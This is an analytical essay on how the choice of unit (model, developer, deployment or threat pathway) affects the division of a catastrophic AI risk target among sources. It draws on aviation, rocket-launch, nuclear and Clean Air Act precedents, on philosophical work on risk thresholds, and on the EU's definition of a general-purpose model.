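# Choosing the unit of account for apportioning catastrophic AI risk

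## Risk targets, shares and units of account

Apportioning catastrophic AI risk means setting a limit on the total chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, then dividing that limit among the sources of the risk. The limit, called the *risk target*, is the highest total risk that a society or regulator accepts, stated as the probability of a given harm in a given period. Each source's part of the target is its *risk share*. The *unit of account* is the kind of thing that counts as one source, and it has to be chosen before the target can be divided. It could be a trained AI model, the training run that produced it, the company that developed it, a deployment of it (its use in a particular setting, with particular users, tools and safeguards), or a threat pathway (a sequence of steps from an AI capability to a catastrophic harm).

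### What a target contains and what dividing it means

Other dangerous industries have used numerical risk limits for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

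The period a risk target covers affects which risks count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle of AI companies, but a twelve-month target would not cover a group that needs several years to develop a biological weapon. A target must also specify whether it limits *absolute risk*, the total risk a source poses, or *marginal risk*, the risk the source adds to a stated baseline. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk. They concede that it is unclear whether the baseline should include present AI systems and, if so, whose.

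Suppose a country accepts a risk of 10 in 10,000 per year that AI causes an event killing at least a million people. Two developers operate there. Alder has four models, each posing a risk of 2 in 10,000, and Birch has one model, posing a risk of 4 in 10,000. If the risks are independent, adding probabilities this small gives a close approximation of the total, which is about 12 in 10,000. The total must therefore fall by about 2 in 10,000.

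Divide the target equally between the developers and each gets 5. Alder, at 8, must cut 3, while Birch, at 4, need do nothing. Divide it equally among the models instead and each of the five gets 2. Now all of Alder's models comply as they stand, and Birch has to halve its risk. (Alder might also gain by splitting one model into two.)

Equal division is a *rule of division*, the method for setting shares once the unit is fixed. Both versions of the example used this rule and differed only in the unit. Other rules would divide by computing power or in proportion to present risk. Under the proportional rule, every source's risk falls by a sixth, so Alder ends at about 6.7 and Birch at about 3.3 whether the regulator counts developers or models. A proposal that specifies only a unit, or only a rule, is therefore not enough to determine anyone's obligations. It also doesn't identify the *duty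 holder*, the person or organisation that must keep a source within its share and is accountable if the source exceeds it. In the example, the duty holders are always Alder and Birch, even when the shares belong to models.

Aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour comes from dividing a larger target. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to an estimate that aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The objective for all systems together was then set at less than one accident in the same number of hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could kill. Using the failure condition as the unit of account and dividing the objective equally among all 100 gives each a target of one in a billion.

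Regulators can also merge units that were previously separate. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket-launch rules once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two hazards would have failed under the old rules and would pass under the new one.

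### Some AI vocabulary

The candidate units for AI are harder to tell apart than rockets or reactors. To explain why, this section uses a few technical terms, whose definitions follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A model is a computer program that, in most current AI, has learned from data. Its weights are the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computing power; in it, the model learns patterns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on additional data to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, which also takes computing power.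 The usual measure of computing power in training is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. This number measures the total amount of computation, not its speed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, alter and run.

Fine-tuning and distillation cause most of the difficulty in accounting. Both produce a model derived from an earlier one, and whether the derived model counts as a new source depends on how "source" is defined.

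### Three tests for a unit

A unit that is easy to define can still be useless for dividing risk. Three tests help to sort the candidates: whether a regulator can name a duty holder (responsibility), whether anyone can estimate the unit's risk (measurement), and whether anyone can change that risk (control). A unit can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

A year after its release, an open-weight model only narrowly meets the responsibility criterion. Its developer is identifiable, but once someone else has modified the weights, it is unclear who should answer for the result. The model fails the control criterion because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can roll back all the copies once the weights are public. It does little better on measurement, since users can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, and the effect of a release on later harm depends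 heavily on context.

A threat pathway can have the opposite profile. One example is ransomware attacks on hospitals by criminals who use AI models they downloaded long ago. Analysts can break such an attack into steps, estimate each and combine the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building risk models of this kind, applies them to AI-enabled cyber offence, and aims to produce results that a regulator could compare with a risk limit. But no single organisation controls the whole pathway, which runs through the model's developer, the criminals and every hospital's IT department. The pathway fails on control only partly, since each hospital can still patch its own systems.

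An autonomous AI agent of unknown origin running on rented servers would pass only the test of control. The server company could shut it down in minutes, but nobody could put a credible probability on the harm from a model and tools they cannot identify. Nobody would know on whose behalf the agent was acting either, so it would fail the test of responsibility unless a law made the server company answer for its tenants.

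Some of these failures result from missing records. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that the United States requires registration of cars, pesticides and securities offerings but has no registration regime specifically for AI. Hadfield proposes one for the most advanced models and another for autonomous agents. Model developers would disclose to the government how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what they know of its risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check the registration, so suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch". Registration would supply a name and a good deal of control, at least over models that pass through a commercial market. It would do less for measurement, because developers would have to report the tests they ran but would not have to run any particular test.

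Measurement is probably the hardest of the three for every candidate unit. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable", partly because companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. There is also no settled view on who should make the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) proposes that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the results with preset tolerances, but it presents this as one coherent option among several.

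One way around the problem is to use a proxy. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank capital rules, multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A regulator could divide up the resulting number fairly easily. But the number is not a probability, so a share of it is not a share of a risk target until someone shows what probability of catastrophe corresponds to a given amount of the proxy.

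### Four jobs a unit can do

People who disagree about whether to regulate models or companies are often talking about different functions of the unit of account. A unit can determine who the rules cover, who is accountable, what assessors examine, and what the numerical limit applies to. The same unit does not have to serve all four functions.

The European Union's AI Act already separates some of these jobs. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Act classes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate it, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. Coverage and assessment therefore attach to the model, while the provider is accountable. Nothing does the fourth job, carrying a probability of harm, because the scheme doesn't include one.

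In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) distinguish more sharply than most between a statute's trigger, which determines who is covered, and its substance. They would prefer both to centre on the developer, and their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research. But they also describe a hybrid in which the model determines only whether its developer is covered. Training a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the developer under rules that reach all its risky activities, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

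They discuss regulation, not numerical shares of a risk target, but the distinction still applies because a regulator who assigns shares must also decide whom to cover and whom to blame. Their objections to using the model as the unit apply less directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by Ball, questions whether "the AI model" can serve as the basic unit of governance, because future models may keep learning, and changing their weights, while in use. That is a serious problem for a threshold that a model crosses once, but a share that is recalculated every year might still work.

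### How risk budgets entered AI safety

Before anyone could divide a limit on AI risk, someone had to separate it from the other limits in circulation. Koessler and colleagues did this in 2024 by distinguishing three kinds of threshold, each with its own function:

- A compute threshold counts the FLOP used in training. It is easy to measure and a very imperfect proxy for risk, so it should only pick out models for closer scrutiny. The EU's 10²⁵ is one, and so was the 10²⁶ in a US executive order that a later administration rescinded.
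- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Crossing it triggers additional safety measures.
- A risk threshold states how much likelihood and severity of harm is too much. In principle this is the right test for a decision. In practice the estimates are too weak to bear the weight.

Their remedy is to work backwards from a risk threshold. A company or regulator sets that threshold, models the pathways from capabilities to harm, and places the capability threshold at the point where risk would exceed the risk threshold. Day-to-day decisions then rest mainly on capabilities, which evaluators can test.

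Only the risk threshold is the same kind of quantity as a risk target. Koessler and colleagues divide the threshold by type of risk, and note that one covering fewer scenarios should be stricter because it covers a smaller fraction of the whole. They do not divide it among companies, but they recognize that if each company's estimate allows for the systems it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

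Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) introduce the word "budget" in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and say that regulators should in principle set it. They then treat the tolerance as an amount that developers may "spend". A developer that wants to concentrate on coding ability, for instance, might allot more of its budget to cyber-misuse and less to other risks. The developer then translates each allotment into pairs of indicators, one for the model's capability and one for how well the safeguards work (their illustration uses a fictional threshold on Cybench, a test of hacking skill). If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development stops until they can.

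So the paper divides the budget by capability within one company, but it omits the step from society's tolerance to the company's budget. One of its sample tolerances is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each took that as their own allowance and used all of it, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 41% a year. The paper's suggested risk register has a related gap. For each risk, it records the level for the company's riskiest model, but keeping to a budget requires adding up the risk from all the company's models. The register does meet the responsibility test well, because for each risk it names a "risk owner", an individual inside the company who is responsible for managing it.

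Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go one level further down, to the parts of a single deployed system. They define the system's risk R as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm weighted by its probability. They split R approximately into parts for datasets, hardware, and models and algorithms, and give each part a budget. The three budgets add up to the system's total budget, B.

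The looser of this scheme's two conditions requires only that the three risks together stay within B, so unused budget in the hardware can offset an excess in the datasets, much as debris could trade against toxic release under the merged launch rule. The stricter condition requires each part to stay within its own budget, which *CENTRY*, a monitoring system, is meant to ensure. It cannot observe the three risks directly, so it infers them from the monitored system's behaviour, and its guarantees depend on how well calibrated those inferences are.

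Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the split is an operational convenience, not a claim about separate causes. They leave out deployment context, human oversight, external tools and interactions among AI systems, though they say that further components could represent these. These omissions are large for catastrophic risk. Expected harm is also an awkward unit, because many small harms can use up the same budget as one unlikely disaster. The most important limitation is that B applies to a single system. Banerjee and Raju do not say how it should relate to other systems' budgets, or how much total expected harm a society would face if a thousand systems each stayed within budget.

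## Why the total depends on what is counted as one source

If a regulator sets a fixed limit on the risk from each source, the total risk still rises with the number of sources. The regulator often does not choose that number, so the limit on each source does not by itself limit the total.

### From a limit on each source to a total

Suppose each source is allowed a probability of at most r of causing a catastrophe in a year. With n sources, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe that year is at most nr, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The sum is too high whenever two of the events can happen together, because it counts those cases twice. The bound holds whether or not the sources are independent.

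If the sources are independent, there is also an exact formula. A source at its limit gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − r, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1 in 10,000, the figures are:

| Number of sources | Upper bound, nr | Exact figure, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
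| 50 | 0.5% | 0.499% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

The same table can be used to find the risk over several years. Fifty sources that stay at the limit for twenty years amount to 1,000 source-years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in those twenty years is about 9.5%.

Sources can also fail together. In the extreme case, where a single event sets off all fifty, the annual chance of any catastrophe falls back to 0.01%, but that event causes fifty catastrophes at once. The expected number of catastrophes per year is nr whether the sources fail together or independently.

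To meet a target R for the total risk from n sources, the regulator can set the limit for each source, r, at about R/n. A target of 0.1% allows ten sources a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, or fifty sources 1 in 50,000 each. Once r is fixed, whoever controls the number of sources also controls the total risk allowed. If the regulator sets r at 1 in 10,000 because it expects ten sources, and fifty appear, the total can reach about five times the target even though every source complies.

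A duty holder can sometimes raise n, the number of sources, by *splitting* one source into several so that each looks acceptable or the group receives more shares. If a source poses a risk of 3 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, its operator can either cut the risk by two-thirds or divide the operation into three parts that each just meet the limit. Dividing it makes the people exposed to the risk no safer. Splitting is hard with a reactor but much easier with an AI model, which a developer can copy and alter cheaply.

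Splitting has a different effect when the regulator divides a fixed target among sources. If five operators have one source each and share the target equally, each gets a fifth. If one operator then splits its source into two, it holds two of six shares, or a third of the target, while the other four drop from a fifth to a sixth each. Splitting therefore harms the other operators, whereas under a fixed limit per source it harms the public by raising the total risk allowed. A divided target also gives operators with legal resources a reason to object to splitting.

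### Acceptable acts and acceptable sets

One might reply that if every source is acceptably safe, the whole set must be too. Moral philosophers have tested a similar principle on a case from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006). *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) restates the case. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. Under the moral theory being tested, it is right to kill a deliberate murderer to save the victims, but wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the benefits. The person with the rifle does not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

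If the theory ruled out any chance of killing an innocent person, almost nobody could act on it. The natural repair is to permit shooting only if the chance of innocence is below some threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10% and that each of two skiers independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each killing is permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the shooter may not kill both. Jackson and Smith suppose that the shooter is skilled enough to kill both with one bullet. That single act carries a 17% risk and looks forbidden, although two separate shots with the same results each looked permissible.

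This argument is about personal morality, but extending it to regulation seems reasonable because a hard risk limit works like the shooter's threshold. Benefits can justify a risk below the limit, but nothing can justify one above it. If so, a regulator can't tell whether a set of sources is acceptable from the limit on each one, and the same risk can pass or fail depending on how somebody divides it into sources.

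Adding up every risk also causes problems, which Huemer (2010) describes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, or 1 in 10,000 for a 10% threshold, a million convictions close to that limit would still punish about a hundred innocent people. If each jury had to count the risks that all other juries took, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty with every trial. If jurors counted only their own past verdicts, one jury might need a 95% probability of guilt while another, having already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence, would need 99%. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the second has used up a lifetime "moral risk budget".

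This objection is serious when applied to defendants in a criminal trial, but much weaker against a regulator of companies. A factory that has used up its pollution permits is not allowed to emit what a rival with permits left can still emit, and few people find that paradoxical. The regulator adds up the companies' risks to protect the people exposed to them, and a company has no obvious right to have its next risk judged as if it were its first.

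Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold differently, arguing that it avoids the paradox if the ban on killing the innocent rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to a 9% chance of being wrongly killed, which is under the threshold, and no one faces 17%. On this view the unit of account is the person at risk, so the shooter may kill both skiers, with one bullet or two.

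Whether it is enough to limit each source separately depends on whom the sources endanger. On the individualist view, a limit for each dam might be enough for fifty dams in fifty valleys, because each dam threatens a different group of people. But fifty possible causes of a global catastrophe all threaten the same people, each of whom can object to the combined risk. Huemer notes that the individualist reply does not remove the paradox when two acts endanger the same person. Such cases are normal with catastrophic risk, though they may seem rare in general.

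Counting by person can also permit a far deadlier act than the one it forbids. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A threshold of 10% for each person forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

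The same thing happens with ordinary safety figures. If fifty sources each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million of the world's 8 billion people, in effect at random, each person's annual risk of death is about 0.6 in a million. That is below the 1 in a million that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable for a plant. A limit on individual risk could therefore allow a 0.5% chance of a million deaths every year, so it cannot replace a limit on the total risk.

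Tarsney proposes counting choices. Whatever the shooter can control independently is a separate choice and should be judged separately. Someone who could have shot either skier alone therefore makes two choices, even with a single bullet. If the shooter can only kill both or neither, shooting is one choice with a 17% risk, so it is forbidden. Tarsney concedes that this result is very counterintuitive.

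Counting choices does not limit the total either. If a thousand people each run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, the probability that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%, and Tarsney sees no reasonable way to permit one of them and not all. But regulators can still use the idea to tell sources apart, by counting two things separately if somebody can stop one without stopping the other.

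Huemer would rather drop the threshold and weight each risk in proportion to its probability. A source at 3 in 10,000 then gets the same weight as three sources at 1 in 10,000 combined, so nobody gains by splitting a source. A tax on risk would have this property. The proportional rule of division has it too, which is why the cuts for Alder and Birch did not depend on whether the regulator counted models or developers. Most safety regulators use hard limits on each source, which lack this property.

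### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, measures public risk as the expected number of casualties (people killed or seriously injured). Expected numbers add exactly whether or not the hazards are independent, so the effect of changing the unit is easy to see.

The FAA gave the history of its limits in the *Federal Register* (2014). In 1999 it adopted the Air Force's limit of 30 in a million per launch, but only for falling debris. It next proposed the same limit for debris, toxic release and blast combined. Commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA thought a single, higher limit would be ideal but had no historical data to defend one. In 2006 it instead applied the limit of 30 to each hazard separately, which tripled the proposed total to 90. A launch could reach that total if its risk was split evenly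 among the three hazards, but it could not go ahead at 31 if all the risk came from debris.

A decade later, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged the hazards under a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. By then the agency could cite data, since the Air Force had adopted the same combined limit after more than 5,000 launches. Companies whose rockets had one dominant hazard gained the most.

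Launch companies also gained from rounding. The new limit has only one significant figure, so an estimate of up to 149 in a million counts as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a company that had itself analysed launch risks, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 was real. The FAA answered that nobody can estimate the risk that finely. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, and valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failing on the next flight. This is a good argument against false precision, but it does not show that the rounding should favour the launch company. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, the true risk of a launch estimated at 149 in a million might be 75 or 298.

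The FAA also had to decide whether a launch and a return from orbit are one source or two. Its old rule for returning vehicles limited the risk from debris to 30 in a million for both phases together. It had refused to set separate limits because they would have added up to 60. In 2010 SpaceX wanted to fly the first commercial spacecraft to return from orbit, with a combined risk of 47 in a million. The FAA granted a waiver, partly because the risk from each phase was below 30 in a million. It treated the two phases as separate events because the spacecraft would check its own condition in orbit, and the decision to begin the return would depend on the result.

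The 2016 rule made this separation permanent, with 1 in 10,000 for each phase. A mission that goes up and comes back can now pose a risk of 200 in a million, or nearly 300 with rounding. (The old 30 covered only debris, so a direct comparison exaggerates how much the FAA loosened the rule.)

The check in orbit is very close to Tarsney's test, since it creates a second decision. The FAA applied the same reasoning to flights that never reach orbit. Sierra Nevada, a spacecraft company, asked for two limits there as well, but the FAA kept one, because the vehicle comes down within minutes and no event intervenes. When a regulator divides one source in two, however, some risk can be left out of both budgets. ACTA pointed out that the FAA's division omits the risk from a spacecraft that fails its check and stays up until its orbit decays and it falls out of control. The FAA agreed, and replied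 that the law lets it license only deliberate returns.

The FAA expected the new limits to make 38 waivers unnecessary over ten years, saving the companies and the agency a combined $8.3 million to $16.7 million. It turned down a request from Blue Origin, another rocket company, for a limit ten times higher. The public's loss is hard to see in the accident record. The FAA cited 238 successful commercial launches between 1989 and early 2013 and called the country's public safety record flawless. But 238 launches at 1 in 10,000 each would produce only 0.024 casualties on average, so a clean record would be likely even if the true risk were ten times the limit.

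Growth in n, the number of operations, has changed the total more. Those 238 launches averaged about ten a year. *Flying*, an aviation magazine, reports that the FAA licensed more than 200 commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year and forecasts thousands of launches over the next decade. If every operation carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected toll would have risen from about one casualty every thousand years to one every fifty years, with no change in the limit.

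The FAA promised in 2016 to review the limit in light of several factors, including growth in the number of launches. More recent pressure has been for lighter regulation. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), which industry and government members wrote for the FAA, urges the agency to keep reviewing its risk thresholds and to regulate only as far as safety requires.

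In the same month, the FAA (2026) finished moving all operators to a rule that lets one licence cover a portfolio of flights, vehicles and launch sites. The agency has issued 14 such licences since 2021. If it had made the licence its unit of account, n would look small and stable while the number of rockets flying multiplied.

US launch rules do guard against Huemer's random city. Alongside its limit on expected casualties, the FAA limits the risk to any individual member of the public to 1 in a million, for each hazard or for the whole mission depending on the vehicle. Neither limit caps the total risk from all launches in a year.

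### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators mostly set their numerical goals for each reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage. But people who live next to a plant with six reactors are exposed to the risk from all six. If each reactor just meets the benchmark, the chance of core damage at the site is about 6 in 10,000 a year. Over 40 years, that is about 2.4%, compared with 0.4% for a single reactor. A benchmark set per reactor therefore lets the risk to neighbours grow with each reactor the operator adds.

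Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, were running when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011, and all three melted down. An analyst who gave each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down per year and treated them as independent would have put the chance of all three melting down in the same year at one in a trillion. The upper bound nr does not depend on independence, so it still holds when sources share a common cause such as a flood. Even simple sums fail when risks interact, because one source then changes the risk of another. At Fukushima, hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked into the building of reactor 4, whose core held no fuel, and exploded there.

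Canada has particular reason to count by site. At the Pickering plant near Toronto, several reactors share safety systems, including a large vacuum building that would draw in radioactive steam after an accident at any of them. After Fukushima, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission asked the operator, Ontario Power Generation, for an assessment of the whole site. This is harder than assessing each reactor separately and adding the results, because analysts have to model accidents that affect several reactors together. There was also no established goal for a whole site to compare the result with, since the existing numerical goals applied to single reactors.

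If each site counted as one source, an operator with many reactors in one place would have to make each of them safer than a lone reactor elsewhere. It could also comply by building its next reactor in another town. The first plant's neighbours would then face less risk, while the country as a whole would face about as much as before. On Aboodi and colleagues' view, this might be an improvement because it weakens the strongest objection any one person could make, but it would do almost nothing towards meeting a national risk target.

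The choice of unit matters more with small reactors. NuScale originally designed a plant with up to twelve of them. If the benchmark applies to each reactor, that plant could have twelve times the core damage frequency allowed for a single large reactor. The danger would not be twelve times as great, because each core would hold far less radioactive material, and NuScale's own estimates of core damage frequency are well below the benchmark. But a limit on accident frequency does not account for the difference in size, so a fair comparison would have to weight each accident by how much radioactive material it could release.

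### Aircraft systems

Unlike the launch and nuclear regulators, aviation regulators set their limit by dividing a total. They split an objective of one accident in 10 million flight hours among an assumed 100 failure conditions, which gave each condition a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

The weak point is the assumed count of 100 conditions, which European guidance on the rule calls arbitrary. If a complicated aircraft had 300 such conditions and each only just met the limit, its systems would cause accidents at three times the intended rate. The manufacturer would still comply, because the rule applies to each condition and regulators do not recalculate the limit for each design. A simple aircraft with ten such conditions would have to be ten times safer than the objective requires. On paper, the assumed count therefore favours makers of complicated aircraft. In practice, many conditions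 probably fall well below the limit, which leaves room for error in the count.

The FAA changed both numbers for small aircraft. It based its guidance for simple single-engine aeroplanes on that class's much worse accident record, and set the objective for all systems combined at one accident in 100,000 flight hours. It then assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, so the limit for each condition was one in a million rather than one in 10 million. This benefited owners of light aircraft, and the FAA argued that it would also improve safety, because the stricter limit had made helpful new cockpit equipment too expensive to certify.

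Splitting is also harder because regulators define a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever combination of faults produces it. If a jammed part, a hydraulic leak or a software error can each cause a pilot to lose all control of pitch, the manufacturer has to add up the probabilities and keep the total to one in a billion, so it gains nothing by replacing one large component with three small ones. A manufacturer could still try to present one condition as several narrower ones, but it would have to persuade the regulator that their effects really differed.

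As with launches, the limit does not cap total exposure. An objective of one accident in 10 million flight hours means one such accident a year for a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, and five for a fleet that flies 50 million. Regulators have accepted this, presumably because each passenger's risk per hour stays the same and more flying brings more benefit. A total that rises with activity is easier to accept for accidents that kill hundreds than for a catastrophe that a society wants to avoid altogether.

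### The Clean Air Act "bubble"

A famous legal dispute over what counts as one source comes from air pollution law, which deals with tons of pollutant rather than probabilities. In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require permits for new or modified "major stationary sources" in areas that failed to meet air quality standards. A source was generally major if it could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. To get a permit, a company had to use very strict pollution controls. Congress left it unclear whether a source was a whole plant or each boiler and furnace within it.

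In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a source in these areas could be either a whole plant or a single piece of equipment, so one large piece of new equipment needed a permit. In 1981, under a new administration, the agency let states treat the whole plant as one source, as if a bubble covered it. A company could then add equipment without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly.

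In an invented example, a plant emits 300 tons a year, 160 of them from an old boiler. The company replaces the boiler with one that emits 150. If each boiler counts as a source, the new one is a major source and needs a permit. The strict controls that come with the permit might cut the boiler's emissions to 30 tons, leaving the plant at 170. If the whole plant counts as the source, its emissions have fallen by 10 tons, so it needs no permit and ends at 290. The company saves the cost of the controls, but people downwind are exposed to pollution from an extra 120 tons of emissions a year.

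The EPA replied that a company facing expensive controls on any new boiler may keep the old one, leaving the plant at 300 tons. The bubble may therefore give cleaner air than the stricter definition if enough companies would otherwise have put off modernising. The definition of a source cannot settle which effect is larger, because that requires evidence about how companies invest.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and others challenged the change and won in the appeals court. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that Congress had not settled the meaning of "source" and that the EPA's reading was reasonable. For forty years American courts cited the case for its general rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled that rule in 2024 but left the holding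 about the Clean Air Act in place.

A large unit can also work against the company. If each boiler counted as a separate source, a company could install five boilers that each emit 90 tons and never own a major source. If the whole plant is the unit, the emissions add up to 450 tons and the plant is a major source. Treating the plant as one source, known as the bubble, makes it harder to stay under a threshold by dividing emissions among several units, but easier to offset an increase in one part of the plant with a reduction in another.

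### Keeping the total under control

One remedy is to fix the number of sources. The aviation regulators did this by assuming a number, which works tolerably well because the number of ways an aircraft can fail grows slowly. Where sources can multiply quickly, the regulator has to enforce the number. It can issue a fixed number of permits, which favours whoever already holds them, or recalculate each source's limit whenever a new source appears. With a target of 0.1%, if the number of sources grew from ten to fifty, the original ten would have to cut their allowed risk by 80% even though they had done nothing differently. That would give them a reason to oppose newcomers, and perhaps to exaggerate the newcomers' dangers.

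Regulators can also define a source so that a company gains nothing by splitting it. Under the EPA's rules, pieces of equipment generally belong to one source if they are in the same industrial group, stand on adjoining land and are under common control. A company therefore cannot turn its boilers into separate sources by putting each in its own subsidiary. Defining aircraft failure conditions by their effects similarly removes the benefit of splitting them. The FAA's reasoning about the check in orbit provides a test for genuine separation.

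The harm done by offsets within a large unit depends on the rest of the rule. Under the merged launch limit, a rocket company may trade debris against toxic release, but the limit still caps the expected casualties from each launch. The Clean Air Act permits, however, were meant to make new equipment as clean as possible, and a company that uses offsets to avoid the permit skips that improvement.

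A cap on the holder goes further because it counts all the sources one operator controls against a single limit. A whole-site limit would do this for the reactors at one plant, and a company-wide limit would also stop the company from complying by moving to another town. Under a company-wide limit, an operator gains nothing by splitting a source and has good reason to cut risk where that is cheapest. The regulator must still decide which subsidiaries, partners and contractors belong to the same holder.

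The total allowed risk can also grow as more companies enter. If five companies are each allowed a risk of 2 in 10,000, the total is at most 10 in 10,000. A sixth company raises that maximum to 12 in 10,000 unless the regulator lowers everyone's cap or refuses the newcomer a licence.

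## Dividing by model

A regulator that gives every AI model its own risk share must first count the models. Since a model is a trained set of weights, the simplest rule would count each different set as one source. But a developer could then get another share with very little effort, by training a model for one more afternoon or storing its weights less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware.

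At the other extreme, a regulator could count everything descended from one pretraining run as a single model, regardless of who did the later work. Developers could no longer multiply their shares so easily, but the developer of an open-weight model would be responsible for any changes that thousands of other people made to it.

### The European definition

The European Union has settled on an intermediate approach in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. The guidelines concern legal duties rather than numerical shares of risk, but a regulator assigning shares would need the same kind of boundary.

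The Commission concedes that developers' methods make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so it defines a model broadly. A model's life starts with its large pretraining run. Any later work on it by the developer, or by a contractor on the developer's behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether done before or after release.

A different test applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the "provider" of the modified version, the party that answers for it under the Act, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is one-third of the original training compute. A company whose modification uses more than that is presumptively the provider of a new model.

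The one-third figure was already in the European Commission's consultation draft. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version makes explicit that the figure applies only to parties other than the original developer. The Commission still gave the figure on its question-and-answer page in April 2026. The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

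### Counting one developer's models

Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier example, pretrains a large model and releases it. It then publishes two checkpoints (versions of the weights saved later in training), as well as a version fine-tuned for programming and a small model distilled from the large one. It also pretrains a medium-sized model from scratch and sells a service that sends easy questions to the small model and hard ones to the large one.

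| Alder's products | Sources, if every set of weights counts | Sources, under the Commission's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 | 1 |
| Two new checkpoints | 2 | 0 |
| Programming version | 1 | 0 |
| Distilled small version | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Medium model, pretrained separately | 1 | 1 |
| Combined service | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 or 3 |

If each model is allowed a risk of 2 in 10,000, Alder's total allowance is 12 in 10,000 on the first count and 4 or 6 in 10,000 on the second.

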